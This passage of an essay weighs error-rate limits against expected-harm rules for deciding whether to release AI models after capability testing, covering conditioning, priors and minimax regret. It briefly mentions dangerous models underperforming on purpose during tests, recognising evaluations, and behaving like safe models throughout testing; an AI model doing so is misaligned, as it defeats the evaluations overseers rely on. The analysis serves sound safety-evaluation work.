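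A defender of error control has a good reply, which is that nobody has to apply the same limit to every kind of danger. A regulator could allow a 10% miss rate for limited danger and 0.1% for catastrophic danger. B then qualifies, A and C both fail, and the regulator still hasn't used a prior. The stricter limit can also be fairly cheap to meet. For a capability rate of 1%, lowering the miss rate from 5% to 0.1% takes 688 clean attempts instead of 299. (This ignores the floor that underperformance puts under the miss rate.)

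Separate limits remove most of the problem, but they require accepting that the choice of limit should depend on severity. Someone then has to decide how much stricter the catastrophic limit should be, and setting the limits in strict inverse proportion to harm gives odd results. A 10% limit for limited danger would imply a 0.01% limit for catastrophic danger, which B fails, while a 0.1% limit for catastrophic danger would imply a 100% limit for limited danger, which excludes no procedure.

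Separate limits can still reject the better test. A fourth procedure might pass 10.5% of models of limited danger and 0.01% of catastrophic ones. It would exceed the 10% limit by half a percentage point, but its expected harm would be 0.0105, a little over half of B's. Rejecting it would be a much smaller mistake than choosing A over B, and a regulator might accept that mistake in return for a rule that is easy to enforce.

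### One miss rate for weak and strong tests

A fixed limit on an error rate can favour the more harmful procedure even when every miss does the same harm. Suppose a test gives each model a score, and dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The two group averages are 2 standard deviations apart on a weak test and 4 apart on a strong test. Testers use the two tests equally often, whether the model is safe or dangerous.

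One policy sets each test's cutoff so that the test misses exactly 5% of dangerous models. Another uses the same likelihood-ratio cutoff for both tests, passing a model if its score is at most about 0.47 times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

| | Weak test | Strong test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% miss rate: misses | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fixed 5% miss rate: false alarms | 36.1% | 0.9% | 18.5% |
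| Constant likelihood ratio: misses | 8.5% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Constant likelihood ratio: false alarms | 26.6% | 3.5% | 15.0% |

The second policy has fewer misses and fewer false alarms on average, so it is better no matter how anyone weighs one error against the other.

The fixed limit does badly because it is strict when avoiding a miss causes many false alarms and lax when it would cause few. On the weak test, it passes a model only if the likelihood ratio is 0.28 or less. On the strong test, it passes models with ratios as high as 4.1, which means that some of their scores are about four times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one. A constant ratio would trade misses against false alarms at the same rate on both tests. Under the fixed limit, when safe and dangerous models are equally common, the tester accepts about 2.8 extra false alarms to avoid one miss on the weak test,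 but accepts an extra miss to avoid only 0.7 false alarms on the strong test. Allowing one more miss on the weak test and one fewer on the strong test would therefore reduce false alarms without increasing the total number of misses.

*A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed‐Level Testing* (2002) describes this kind of behaviour in terms of gambling. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose choices don't fit expected-utility maximisation will accept combinations of bets that are sure to lose. The paper measures how fast they lose, which distinguishes slightly inconsistent procedures from grossly inconsistent ones.

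The problem gets worse as tests improve. If the averages were 6 standard deviations apart, a test with a 5% miss rate would give false alarms on fewer than 1 safe model in 100,000. Moving the cutoff to the midpoint would reduce misses to 0.13% and increase false alarms only to 0.13%. A 5% limit on misses permits this, but Neyman and Pearson's instruction is to find the test with the fewest false alarms within the limit. That test has a miss rate of the full 5%, so the entire benefit of better testing goes to reducing false alarms.

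#### The Lindley-Savage argument

Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage used comparisons like this to argue that anyone who chooses consistently among tests must behave like a Bayesian. Birnbaum (1977) formalised their argument to criticise it in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*.

Each test can be plotted as a point, with its miss rate on one axis and its false alarm rate on the other. One premise of the argument is that some two different points, P and P′, are equally good. Birnbaum grants this. A perfect test is better than one with a 10% false alarm rate and no misses, which is better than one with 10% of each error. If both error rates rise together from zero to 10%, some point along the way should be exactly as good as the second test.

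The second assumption is that, for any third test R and any coin, someone who is indifferent between P and P′ should also be indifferent between "P on heads, R on tails" and "P′ on heads, R on tails". On the graph, the first mixture lies on the line from R to P, and the second lies the same fraction of the way from R to P′. The line joining the two mixtures is therefore parallel to the line joining P and P′. Repeating this with other coins and other choices of R fills the graph with parallel lines, each connecting tests that are equally good.

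Parallel lines mean that the chooser trades misses against false alarms at the same rate, whichever test is in use. For a Bayesian, that rate is the cost ratio *L* multiplied by the prior odds of danger. Savage concluded that a consistent chooser is "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not".

A test for help with pandemics and a test for help with phishing should have different cutoffs, because the harms differ and the prior odds may differ too. But the argument rules out using the same miss rate for a weak test and a strong test of the same danger merely because 5% is customary.

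#### Setting the level by cost

Some proponents of error control had already noticed this problem. Lehmann (1958) complained that textbook practice fixes one error rate and leaves the other "to the mercy of the experiment". He proposed taking the achievable power into account when choosing the significance level.

One simple way to do this is to keep the two error rates in a fixed proportion. If testers set each cutoff so that the false alarm rate is three times the miss rate, the weak test has 8.7% misses and 26.1% false alarms, and the strong test has 1.3% and 3.8%. The averages are 5.0% and 15.0%, almost the same as with a constant likelihood ratio, and the testers don't have to state a prior. They do have to choose the ratio of three, and it is hard to see how they could defend that choice without discussing how bad each kind of error is, and probably how common dangerous models are.

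Later proposals explicitly weigh the two types of error against each other. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) proposes choosing the test that minimises the sum of the two error rates. *Blending Bayesian and Classical Tools to Define Optimal Sample-Size-Dependent Significance Levels* (2019) minimises a weighted sum, so the significance level changes with the sample size.

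*Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, a guide to software for such calculations, considers a comparison between two groups of 64 in which the effect is either zero or half a standard deviation. If these are equally likely and both errors are equally harmful, the best false alarm rate is 10.0%, with a miss rate of 12.2%. The usual 5% level would give a miss rate of about 20%. If a miss were four times as harmful as a false alarm, the best rates would be roughly 24% for false alarms and 5% for misses, and keeping the usual level would nearly double the expected harm.

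Setting the level by cost answers the second counterexample completely, but it gives up the main attraction of error control, which was that a developer and a regulator who disagreed about the prior could still agree on the limit. The limit now depends on a cost ratio, the prior odds and the size of effect that testers want to detect. *Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) calls this a local view of optimisation, because a level is best only for particular values of quantities such as effect size and sample size.

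#### Birnbaum's reply

Birnbaum rejected the assumption about mixtures. He distinguished a behavioural decision, such as a manufacturer's decision to sell a batch of lamps, from an evidential one, such as a geneticist's conclusion that two genes lie on the same chromosome. The geneticist might prefer a test with a 5% chance of each error to one with a 10% chance of one error and no chance of the other, because the first gives strong evidence whatever the result, while the second might give only weak evidence.

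Suppose the geneticist is also indifferent between a test with error rates of 10% and 0% and one with 0% and 10%. By the mixture assumption, choosing between them by coin toss should be as good as using either one. But the coin toss has average error rates of 5% and 5%, and the geneticist prefers a test with those rates to either of the original two. Birnbaum sees nothing irrational in this. A person who cares about evidence cares which test produced the result, and the average error rates don't show that.

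This seems right about evidence, but it gives little support to a fixed miss rate in release decisions, because a developer deciding whether to release a model is in the lamp manufacturer's position, where Birnbaum accepts the mixture assumption. He adds that people may reasonably want evidence before they act when no formal model of the decision is realistic, which fairly describes catastrophic AI harm. But the comparison in the table doesn't require an estimate of harm. It assumes only that all misses are equally bad.

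*Decisions as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's Confidence Concept* (2016), a Bayesian response to Birnbaum, points out that Lindley and Savage worked within the formal framework that Neyman and Pearson chose. If that framework leaves out something essential about evidence, that is a problem for Neyman and Pearson as well as for Lindley and Savage.

### A good average that hides a bad test

Cox had made Birnbaum's point about averages two decades earlier, in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958). He imagined a scientist who has two instruments, one far more precise than the other, and measures an unknown quantity once. A random device picks the instrument, and the scientist knows which one it picked.

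The scientist wants to test whether the quantity is zero, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis. The obvious method rejects zero when the measurement is more than 1.64 standard deviations above it, using the standard deviation of the instrument in hand. Rejecting at 1.28 standard deviations with the poor instrument and 5 with the good one gives more power on average. The error rate is then about 10% with the poor instrument and almost zero with the good one, which averages to 5%. The stricter cutoff loses little power because the good instrument will still detect any effect of interest.

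Fraser (2004), in *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, turns this into a story about a consultant who advertises that his 95% confidence intervals are shorter on average than his competitors'. He gives clients with precise instruments slightly longer intervals than they need, and clients with poor instruments much shorter ones. The intervals for the poor instruments contain the true value only 90% of the time, but the overall rate is still 95%.

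#### A long test and a short one

The same thing can happen in a safety test. As in an earlier example, suppose that 1% of models succeed at a catastrophic task in 1% of attempts and would do 1,000 units of harm if released, while the rest never succeed. The testers normally make 3,000 attempts, but in a random 5% of cases a problem such as a computing outage cuts the test to 30 attempts. They release any model that never succeeds during its test.

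The long test almost never misses a dangerous model, while the short one misses 74% of them (0.99³⁰). The average miss rate is 5% of 74%, or 3.7%, so the procedure as a whole meets a 5% limit.

A more careful developer would hold back any model that got only the short test. This nearly eliminates misses but creates a 5% false alarm rate. Both policies meet the limit, so the Neyman-Pearson rule selects the one with fewer false alarms, which is to release after the short test. That policy has an expected harm of 0.37 units. Holding the model back has the lower expected loss unless an unnecessary delay causes a loss of more than about 7.5 units.

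An even better option is to finish the test. Making 269 more attempts whenever the outage occurs would increase the average number of attempts by less than 0.5% and cut the miss rate from 3.7% to 0.25%. A 5% limit gives the developer no reason to do this, because a 3.7% miss rate already meets it.

Bayesian Spectacles' *The Frequentist Chef* quotes the physicist Edwin Jaynes on how a method can become more reliable for one class of results and less reliable for another without any change in its long-run performance. Someone who has to act on one result needs to know which class it belongs to.

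#### Outages that didn't happen

*Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles* (Wakker, 1999) describes a stranger version in which the measuring instrument might not work at all. In the safety-test equivalent, there is a 50% chance that the testing system will be down, in which case the developer holds the model back. A dangerous model can then get through only when the system works, so the working test can have a miss rate of 10% and still keep the overall miss rate at 5%. This takes 230 clean attempts instead of 299.

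On the day, the system works. The testers stop after 230 attempts because of an outage that didn't happen.

Wakker thinks that events known not to have occurred should not influence a decision, a principle he sums up as "Don't believe in ghosts". He shows that Neyman-Pearson theory violates this principle, because it fixes the whole plan before the experimenter knows whether an instrument will work. He notes that practitioners commonly ignore the theory and look at their data before choosing a test. He sympathises with them, although this makes their reported error rates wrong.

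### Conditioning on the test that was run

Cox's remedy, which statisticians call conditioning, was to calculate error rates for the instrument actually used. In the AI example, testers would report a miss rate of 74% after a short test and nearly zero after a long one. A 5% limit on each test's miss rate would stop them from passing any model after 30 attempts.

Cox's rule is formally called the weak conditionality principle. Error Statistics' *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025), an excerpt from Mayo's book, introduces it with a joke about a woman who tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. She gets the less reliable scale and claims that her method is right 75% of the time. Mayo argues that conditioning belongs within error control. The tester still asks how often a method would go wrong in repeated use, but considers only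 repetitions of the test that produced the result.

Berger calls this approach conditional frequentism and shows that it keeps the long-run guarantee. In his example, two measurements are each equally likely to be one unit above or below the truth. If they differ, the truth must be halfway between them. If they agree, a guess that the truth is one unit lower is right half the time. The method is right 75% of the time overall, but a conditional frequentist would report 100% confidence when the measurements differ and 50% when they agree. These reports also average 75%, and Berger finds that they reduce the average squared error of the stated confidence from 3/16 to 2/16.

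#### When averages still matter

Cox conceded that the test that is best on average "is in order" if the aim is to follow a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubted that anyone would sensibly want those properties. He called it "surely no good" for learning from the data in hand.

According to Error Statistics, Lehmann later took a similar position. He thought that conditioning should take precedence over average power in science, but that average behaviour might be what matters in some cases of acceptance sampling. This exception is awkward because a release test is a kind of acceptance sampling.

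But it doesn't justify releasing a model after 30 attempts. A developer comparing whole testing plans should use average miss rates, because each plan's expected harm depends on them. But "release after any clean run" is a worse plan, on average, than "release only after a long clean run", unless delay is very expensive. The mistake was to accept any average below 5% as good enough. Minimising expected harm leads to the same decision whether the developer makes it before the test or after the outage, so the developer never has to choose between following the plan and using what is known.

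Fraser describes an older version of this disagreement. In 1939 the statistician B. L. Welch used an example much like Cox's to argue against conditioning, because it sacrificed average performance. Fraser thinks they reached opposite conclusions partly because Welch was thinking about decisions and Cox about inference. But he also gives an example with two measurements whose errors are spread evenly over a fixed range. Welch's criterion there favours the 75% confidence interval with the shortest average length, which gives the full range of possible values three-quarters of the time and no values the rest of the time.

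#### Conditioning with a fixed level

Conditioning alone leads back to the second counterexample. A tester who conditions and then requires a 5% miss rate from every test is following the fixed policy in the earlier table, which has an 18.5% false alarm rate. The policy that did better in that table allowed the weak test to miss 8.5% of dangerous models, much as Cox's most powerful method allowed the poor instrument a 10% error rate.

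The two results are compatible if testers treat choosing a cutoff and reporting error rates as separate tasks. They should choose the cutoff using the prior odds and the harm from each kind of error. This can justify a higher miss rate on a weak test, because demanding 5% would stop too many safe models. But they should still report the error rates of the test they ran. If a model took the weak test, the regulator should be told that the miss rate is 8.5%, not 4.9%. This approach keeps the error rates of error control but gives up the uniform limit on them.

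### How far conditioning should go

Cox allowed conditioning on a feature of the test only if the feature is ancillary, meaning that it carries no information about the unknown quantity. The outage qualifies if it happens at random. But suppose that developers cut tests short when they are in a hurry, and that they hurry most over their most capable models. If 20% of dangerous models get the short test instead of 5%, the average miss rate rises from 3.7% to about 15%, and a short test is itself evidence that the model is dangerous. Testers still shouldn't use the average, but they would also need to estimate how often dangerous and safe models get the short test.

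The same problem arises with signs that a model has recognised an evaluation. If capable models show these signs more often, the signs are evidence about the model as well as about the quality of the test. Treating the runs that contain them only as results from a worse test would ignore that evidence.

There can also be more than one feature to condition on. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, repeats Debabrata Basu's example of estimating the correlation between paired measurements, where one set holds the first measurement of each pair and the other holds the second. Neither set carries any information about the correlation on its own. A statistician can condition on either one, and the two choices lead to different estimates.

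Berger thinks it is often necessary to condition even when no ancillary feature is available. One of his examples matches the strong test described earlier, in which the average scores of safe and dangerous models are 4 standard deviations apart. If the cutoff is halfway between the averages, both error rates are 2.3%. A model that scores exactly at the cutoff passes, and so does one with a typical safe score. The official miss rate is 2.3% for both, but the first score is equally probable for a dangerous and a safe model, while the second is about 3,000 times as probable for a safe one. Conditioning on which test was used can't distinguish the two models, because both took the same test.

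The natural next step is to condition on the score itself, which leaves very little of error control. In 1962 Birnbaum published what looked like a proof that this step is required. He started from two principles that almost everybody accepted: Cox's rule about using the instrument that made the measurement, and the rule that a summary which keeps all the relevant information can replace the full data. From these he derived the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence depends only on how probable the actual result is under each hypothesis. Results that could have occurred but didn't, including those used to calculate every miss rate, would then be irrelevant to the evidence.

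Berger accepts the conclusion. Mayo argues that the proof is circular and that a tester can condition on the instrument without going any further, though she acknowledges that some disagree. Birnbaum later regretted the result, and in 1975 he referred to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

A regulator can deal with the short test without settling this dispute, because both sides agree that 30 clean attempts are weak evidence and that the 3,000 attempts made on other models don't strengthen it. Their disagreement matters more for borderline scores, where a report that gives only the test's miss rate would leave out how close the model came to failing. Including the likelihood ratio as well would satisfy Berger without requiring Mayo to concede anything.

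## Cases in which expected harm favours the less reliable procedure

B has lower expected harm than A because the calculation uses the prior and the size of each harm. If any of these inputs is badly wrong, the same calculation can favour a test that misses most catastrophic models.

### A prior of one in a million

Suppose the developer keeps the probability of limited danger at 0.09 but thinks that only one model in a million is catastrophic. C then has the lowest expected harm, although it passes 60% of catastrophic models.

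| | Expected harm if 1 in a million is catastrophic | Expected harm if 1 in 100 is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 0.0046 | 0.5045 |
| Procedure B | 0.0090 | 0.019 |
| Procedure C | 0.0015 | 6.0009 |

If the true figure is 1 in 100, C does about 316 times as much harm as B. The test results would do little to correct the developer's mistake, because with a prior of 1 in a million, a flag from C raises the probability that the model is catastrophic only to about 2 in a million.

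A defender of expected harm can reply that C is the best test if one in a million is right, and that the developer's error was to be so sure of that figure. Suppose the developer admits some chance that critics who say 1 in 100 are correct, and averages the two figures, weighted by that chance, to get a new prior. C has the lowest expected harm if the critics' chance of being right is below about 1 in 1,800, A if it is between that and about 1 in 110, and B if it is higher. So C is the right choice only for a developer who is almost certain that the critics are wrong, and being unable to imagine something is poor evidence for that much certainty about a new technology.

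### Who chooses the prior

A developer with a product to sell would benefit from a low prior. The threshold for release, τ, is 1 divided by the product of *L* and the prior odds, so lowering the prior odds reduces the evidence needed by the same factor. If *L* is 100, the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is zero, a developer who starts at a 50% chance of danger needs 459 clean attempts before release. A developer who starts at 10% needs 240, and one who starts at 1% needs only one.

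With a prior of one in a million, τ is about 10,000. The developer could then release a model even after a result thousands of times as probable for a dangerous model as for an acceptable one. A verified success would still show that the model has the capability, but an ambiguous score would not stop the release.

Kaur wants developers to publish *L* and the prior odds alongside each clean result, and to register their decision criteria before the test. Readers could then see when a developer had chosen a convenient prior, though the developer could still use it. Kaur accepts that no change of method can remove the conflict of interest and recommends independent evaluators. Publishing these figures would be a big change from current practice. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact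 denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate.

Independent evaluators can also be overconfident. Berger notes that priors that statisticians construct by questioning people are often too concentrated, so the intervals calculated from them are too narrow. His empirical frequentism would expose this overconfidence by comparing stated probabilities with results over many real problems.

Testers could make this comparison by recording a probability before each test. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 50 capabilities and testers then find five of them. If the forecasts were right and the capabilities independent, testers would find five or more in only about one in 7,000 such series. Testers would then have no good reason to trust that forecaster's estimate of one in a million for another capability. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because a forecaster can judge 1% chances well without being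 able to judge much smaller ones. Checking a one-in-a-million claim directly would take about three million models.

### One clean run, two predictions

Suppose a model fails all of 3,000 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and users will later make ten million attempts under the same conditions. People with no stake in the answer can disagree just as widely about how many of the users' attempts will succeed.

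One analyst uses a uniform prior, which treats every capability rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *n* failures, the plausibility of each rate *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected rate is therefore

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 3,000 failures this is 1 in 3,002, or about 3,300 successes in ten million attempts.

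The formula is Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains why many scholars disliked it. A uniform prior gives zero probability to any exact value, so this analyst can never conclude that the rate is zero, however many failures they see. After *n* failures, the analyst still gives a 50% chance of at least one success in the next *n* + 1 attempts. In 1932 Haldane proposed putting some probability on an exact law, which here is the claim that the model can never do the task.

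A second analyst follows Haldane and assigns probability 1/2 to a rate of exactly zero, spreading the other half uniformly between 0 and 1. A model with a rate of zero always produces a clean run. Under the uniform half, the probability of a clean run is ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p*, which equals 1/(*n* + 1). A clean run therefore multiplies the odds in favour of zero by *n* + 1 and leaves a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the model has the capability. If it does, the expected rate is 1/(*n* + 2), as before. The overall expected rate is the product of the two, 1/(*n* + 2)², or about 1 in 9 million. The second analyst therefore expects about one success, compared with the first analyst's 3,300.

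The second figure is an average over two possibilities. There is a 1 in 3,002 chance that the model has the capability, in which case the analyst expects thousands of successes, and otherwise there will be none.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also correct Haldane's formula for other starting odds. If *P* is the prior probability that the rate is exactly zero, the expected rate after a clean run of *n* trials is (1 − *P*) / ((*n* + 2)(*nP* + 1)).

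| Prior probability that the rate is exactly zero | Expected successes in ten million attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,331 |
| 1% | 106 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.12 |

The prediction also depends on the rest of the prior. A uniform distribution puts 90% of its weight on success rates above 10%, which is an odd belief about a rare capability. Wagenmakers and colleagues give formulas for priors that put more weight on low rates. If the second analyst keeps even odds that the rate is zero but otherwise expects a rate of around 1 in 1,000, the prediction rises from about one success to about 500, because a run of 3,000 failures practically excludes a rate of 10% but is much weaker evidence against a rate of 1 in 5,000.

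A single success would end most of the disagreement because it would rule out a success rate of zero. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* shows that someone with Haldane's kind of prior would then make the same prediction as someone with a uniform prior. If the model succeeded on its 3,001st attempt, the first two analysts would both expect about 6,700 successes in the next ten million attempts.

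Until a success occurs, error control avoids the dispute because both analysts get the same 95% upper bound on the success rate, 0.1%. That bound allows for up to 10,000 successes in ten million attempts. It is a poor substitute for a prediction, but a regulator can use it without deciding which analyst is right.

### Sets of priors

Analysts can also work with a set of priors instead of choosing one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this to estimate the chance that a language model will complete a series of future tasks without failing. The method updates every prior in the set on the same results and reports the range of resulting probabilities. It assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover an agent that carries its memory from one step of an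 attack to the next.

Using a range of priors shows how much a conclusion depends on the prior. If the share of catastrophic models could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, B's expected harm lies between 0.009 and 0.019, while C's lies between 0.0015 and 6. B's expected harm is much less sensitive to the prior, though C's could be slightly lower. For the 3,000-attempt test, the priors in the table above give anything from 0.12 to 3,331 successes, so a report that gave only one of those numbers would mostly reflect its author's prior.

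#### Taking the worst prior in the set

Reliability engineers have developed a cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to driverless cars. They argue that specifying a complete prior forces assessors to make assumptions they can't justify, and that these assumptions strongly affect the result when a test produces few or no failures. A partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, is easier to defend. The assessor then considers every prior that fits this belief and reports the least favourable result.

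A partial statement of confidence can still support useful claims. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model's capability rate is at most 1 in 100,000, says nothing else about the rate, and wants to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. The worst case puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000. If the model then shows no sign of the capability in 3,000 attempts, the assessor can be at least 99.4% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

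*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the mathematics and allows for a rate of exactly zero. Its formula gives a third answer to the question that divided the two analysts. Suppose someone accepts the even odds on zero but won't say how to spread the other half of the probability. The worst prior puts all of it on a rate of about 1 in 2,350. A model with that rate has a 28% chance of never succeeding in 3,000 attempts, and it would then succeed thousands of times in use. Averaging this with the chance that the rate is zero gives about 930 expected successes.

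The worst prior depends on the claim, and Salako and Muhammad stress that no prior is conservative for every purpose. If the same person asks for the chance of at least one success in ten million attempts, the worst prior puts the other half on a rate slightly below one in a million. A model with that rate would almost certainly pass the test and then almost certainly succeed at some point afterwards. The worst-case chance of a success is therefore about 50%, the same as before the test.

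All this caution requires more testing. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor wants about 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and takes the worst prior that fits them, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Salako and Muhammad also warn that correlated results can make a big difference, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses.

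#### Evidence for a rate of zero

The partial belief still needs justification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests two ways to estimate the probability that aircraft software contains no dangerous faults. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given standard would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw, or count how many such programs have flown without failing.

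Rushby and colleagues also explain how roughly a thousand test flights could support the certification of an aircraft type that will make hundreds of millions of flights. Certifiers need confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those months then provide the evidence for the next six. An AI developer could widen access to a model in the same way, but only if an early failure would be small enough to survive and the developer could withdraw the model afterwards, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

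The prior probability of zero is also harder to support for a language model. Certifiers can inspect how engineers designed and checked an aircraft program, but Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a machine-learning system correct in that way. They suggest basing confidence on simpler safety systems around it, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. That may help support a claim about a model's safeguards, but it is not evidence about whether the model itself has the capability.

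### Harms large enough to decide everything

The number of attempts a test needs grows with the logarithm of *L*, the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm, so a very large *L* is manageable if the test works as intended. Suppose a developer thinks that a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. A clean run must then cut the odds of danger by a factor of a million. For a dangerous rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of zero, this takes 1,375 attempts, about three times the 459 needed when *L* is 100.

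If dangerous models have a 2% chance of underperforming throughout the test, however, at least 2% of them will produce a clean run of any length. A clean run can therefore never reduce the odds of danger below 1 to 50. Release requires odds of 1 to 1,000,000, so the developer will withhold the model whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. For the same reason, paying for a test that misses 2% of dangerous models instead of one that misses 60% would be pointless. The developer minimises expected loss by skipping both tests and withholding every model, a procedure with no misses and a 100% false alarm rate.

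This verdict is correct if the inputs are. Release could be justified if other evidence reduced the prior odds to 1 in 20,000, if safeguards made a miss less than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, or if testers showed that underperformance was rarer than one in a million. More attempts would not help. The result is a serious objection to expected harm only if the developer chose the figure of a million because it sounded serious enough.

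#### A tiny chance of something much worse

An extreme harm can also determine which test looks best. Suppose the running example has a fourth state, with a probability of one in a billion and a harm of 10¹² units. The product of the two is 1,000, so each percentage point in the miss rate for this state adds 10 units of expected harm. If B misses 50% of models in this state and C misses 49%, B's expected harm is 500.02 and C's is 496.0. C looks better because of a one-point difference on a capability that no model has shown, even though it misses 60% of the catastrophic models that the developer expects to see.

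One response is to cap the harm at the death of everyone alive. If 1,000 units stand for 10,000 deaths, the cap is about 800 million units, far below 10¹². With that cap, B's expected harm is 0.42 and C's is 6.4. But the cap offers limited protection, because C again has the lower expected harm if the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million. People who count future generations would also reject the cap.

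Sensitivity analysis is a better defence. The developer varies the miss rates for the fourth state within the range the evidence allows and checks whether the ranking changes. Nobody can distinguish a 49% miss rate from a 50% one without a supply of models in that state. If the developer treats the two rates as equal, the fourth state adds the same amount to both tests' expected harm, and B wins on the other states however large the harm is. If there were good evidence that C caught 90% of the worst models and B caught 10%, it would be reasonable for that difference to outweigh everything else.

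### Steinhardt's defence of guarantees

The remedy in all these replies is more care with priors. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt instead argues for methods that work without a prior in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, an essay he describes as deliberately one-sided. He accepts the complete class theorem, which links good procedures to priors, but finds it of little use because it doesn't show which prior to choose. A Bayesian procedure with a bad prior can still perform terribly, as C does with a prior of one in a million.

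Steinhardt's main case for guarantees comes from online learning, in which someone makes a series of predictions and sees the result after each one. He imagines betting on horses after watching how other people bet. A suitable algorithm is guaranteed to do almost as well overall as the best of the other bettors, even if there are a billion of them and an adversary picks the winners. He calls the shortfall "regret", measured against the best bettor rather than the best possible decision. If losses per race lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound on total regret is √(*T* ln *N* / 2) for *T* races and *N* bettors. With a billion bettors and 10,000 races, that is at most about 0.03 per race.

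Steinhardt also disputes the claim that Bayesians are more open about their assumptions. In his account, the frequentist assumes that at least one of the available models is good and guarantees an error close to that model's, while the Bayesian assumes that the data came from the prior, which is rarely true. Error control fits his description. A 299-attempt test misses at most 5% of models with a capability rate of 1% or more, if the attempts are independent and the rate is constant. A regulator can investigate both conditions without asking what the developer believes.

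The horse-racing guarantee itself is much less useful for release decisions. Suppose a developer has ten advisers, decides whether to release each of 100 models, and could lose up to 1,000 units on each. The bound allows a shortfall of about 107 units per model, more than ten times the expected harm of releasing every model untested. The developer would also need to know the loss each adviser's choice would have caused, but it never finds out what would have happened if it had released a model it held back.

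Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had earlier complained about the assumptions behind frequentist guarantees, replied in the comments that Bayesianism is a background theory of why methods work, not a set of algorithms. He also asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy and then, once it became clever enough, found another way to produce them. A guarantee about average performance over many rounds doesn't protect against a first disaster of that kind.

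The guarantee of error control doesn't depend on later rounds, but it covers only the dangerous states on the regulator's list. Suppose the list includes a model that behaves exactly like a safe one throughout every test. A, B and C each pass 90% of safe models, so each would pass this model 90% of the time. All three would then have a worst-case miss rate of at least 90%, and error control would give no basis for choosing among them. To get a useful limit on the miss rate, the regulator has to leave such models off the list, judging either that they are too unlikely to matter or that some other safeguard will deal with them.

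## Rules that combine the two criteria

Error control doesn't account for how much harm a missed capability would do, and expected harm depends on a prior that may be badly wrong. Some rules avoid both problems by using the harms without a prior. Others keep the prior but limit the damage if it is wrong. One approach sets the error limit by what a dishonest developer would stand to gain.

### The smallest worst case

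Write R(θ, *d*) for procedure *d*'s risk in state θ, which is its average loss there, and let *F* again be the loss from holding back a safe model. The minimax loss rule selects the procedure with the smallest value of

max R(θ, *d*), over all states θ.

| | Safe | Limited danger | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with A | 0.1*F* | 0.05 | 50 |
| Expected loss with B | 0.1*F* | 0.1 | 1 |
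| Expected loss with C | 0.1*F* | 0.01 | 600 |

If *F* is at most 10 units, the largest losses are 50 for A, 1 for B and 600 for C, so the rule selects B. Like error control, the rule depends only on the worst state, but it weights each miss by its harm. The developer has to estimate *F* and the harm in each state, but doesn't need a prior.

The minimax loss rule gives poor results if withholding a model is costly even when the model is dangerous. Suppose the developer loses 20 units of revenue whenever it withholds a model, leaving out the state of limited danger for simplicity. A developer who withholds every model always loses 20 units per model. With procedure B, a catastrophic model has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and a 99.9% chance of causing a loss of 20, which averages 20.98. Under the rule, the developer should therefore skip the test and withhold every model, and this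 would be true even if B missed only one catastrophic model in a billion.

Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, traces this objection to Leonard Savage, who in 1951 called the rule "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

Savage's alternative was to compare regrets. Regret is the loss from a decision minus the loss from the best decision for the true state, so it leaves out losses that nobody could have avoided. The minimax regret rule selects the procedure with the smallest value of

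max [R(θ, *d*) − lowest possible loss in θ], over all states θ.

In the example with lost revenue, withholding everything has a regret of 20 units if the model is safe and none if it is catastrophic. B has a regret of 2 if the model is safe (10% of 20) and 0.98 if it is catastrophic (0.1% of 980). B's largest regret is therefore 2, so the rule selects B over withholding everything. In the original example, the best decision for each state causes no loss, so regret equals loss and both rules select B.

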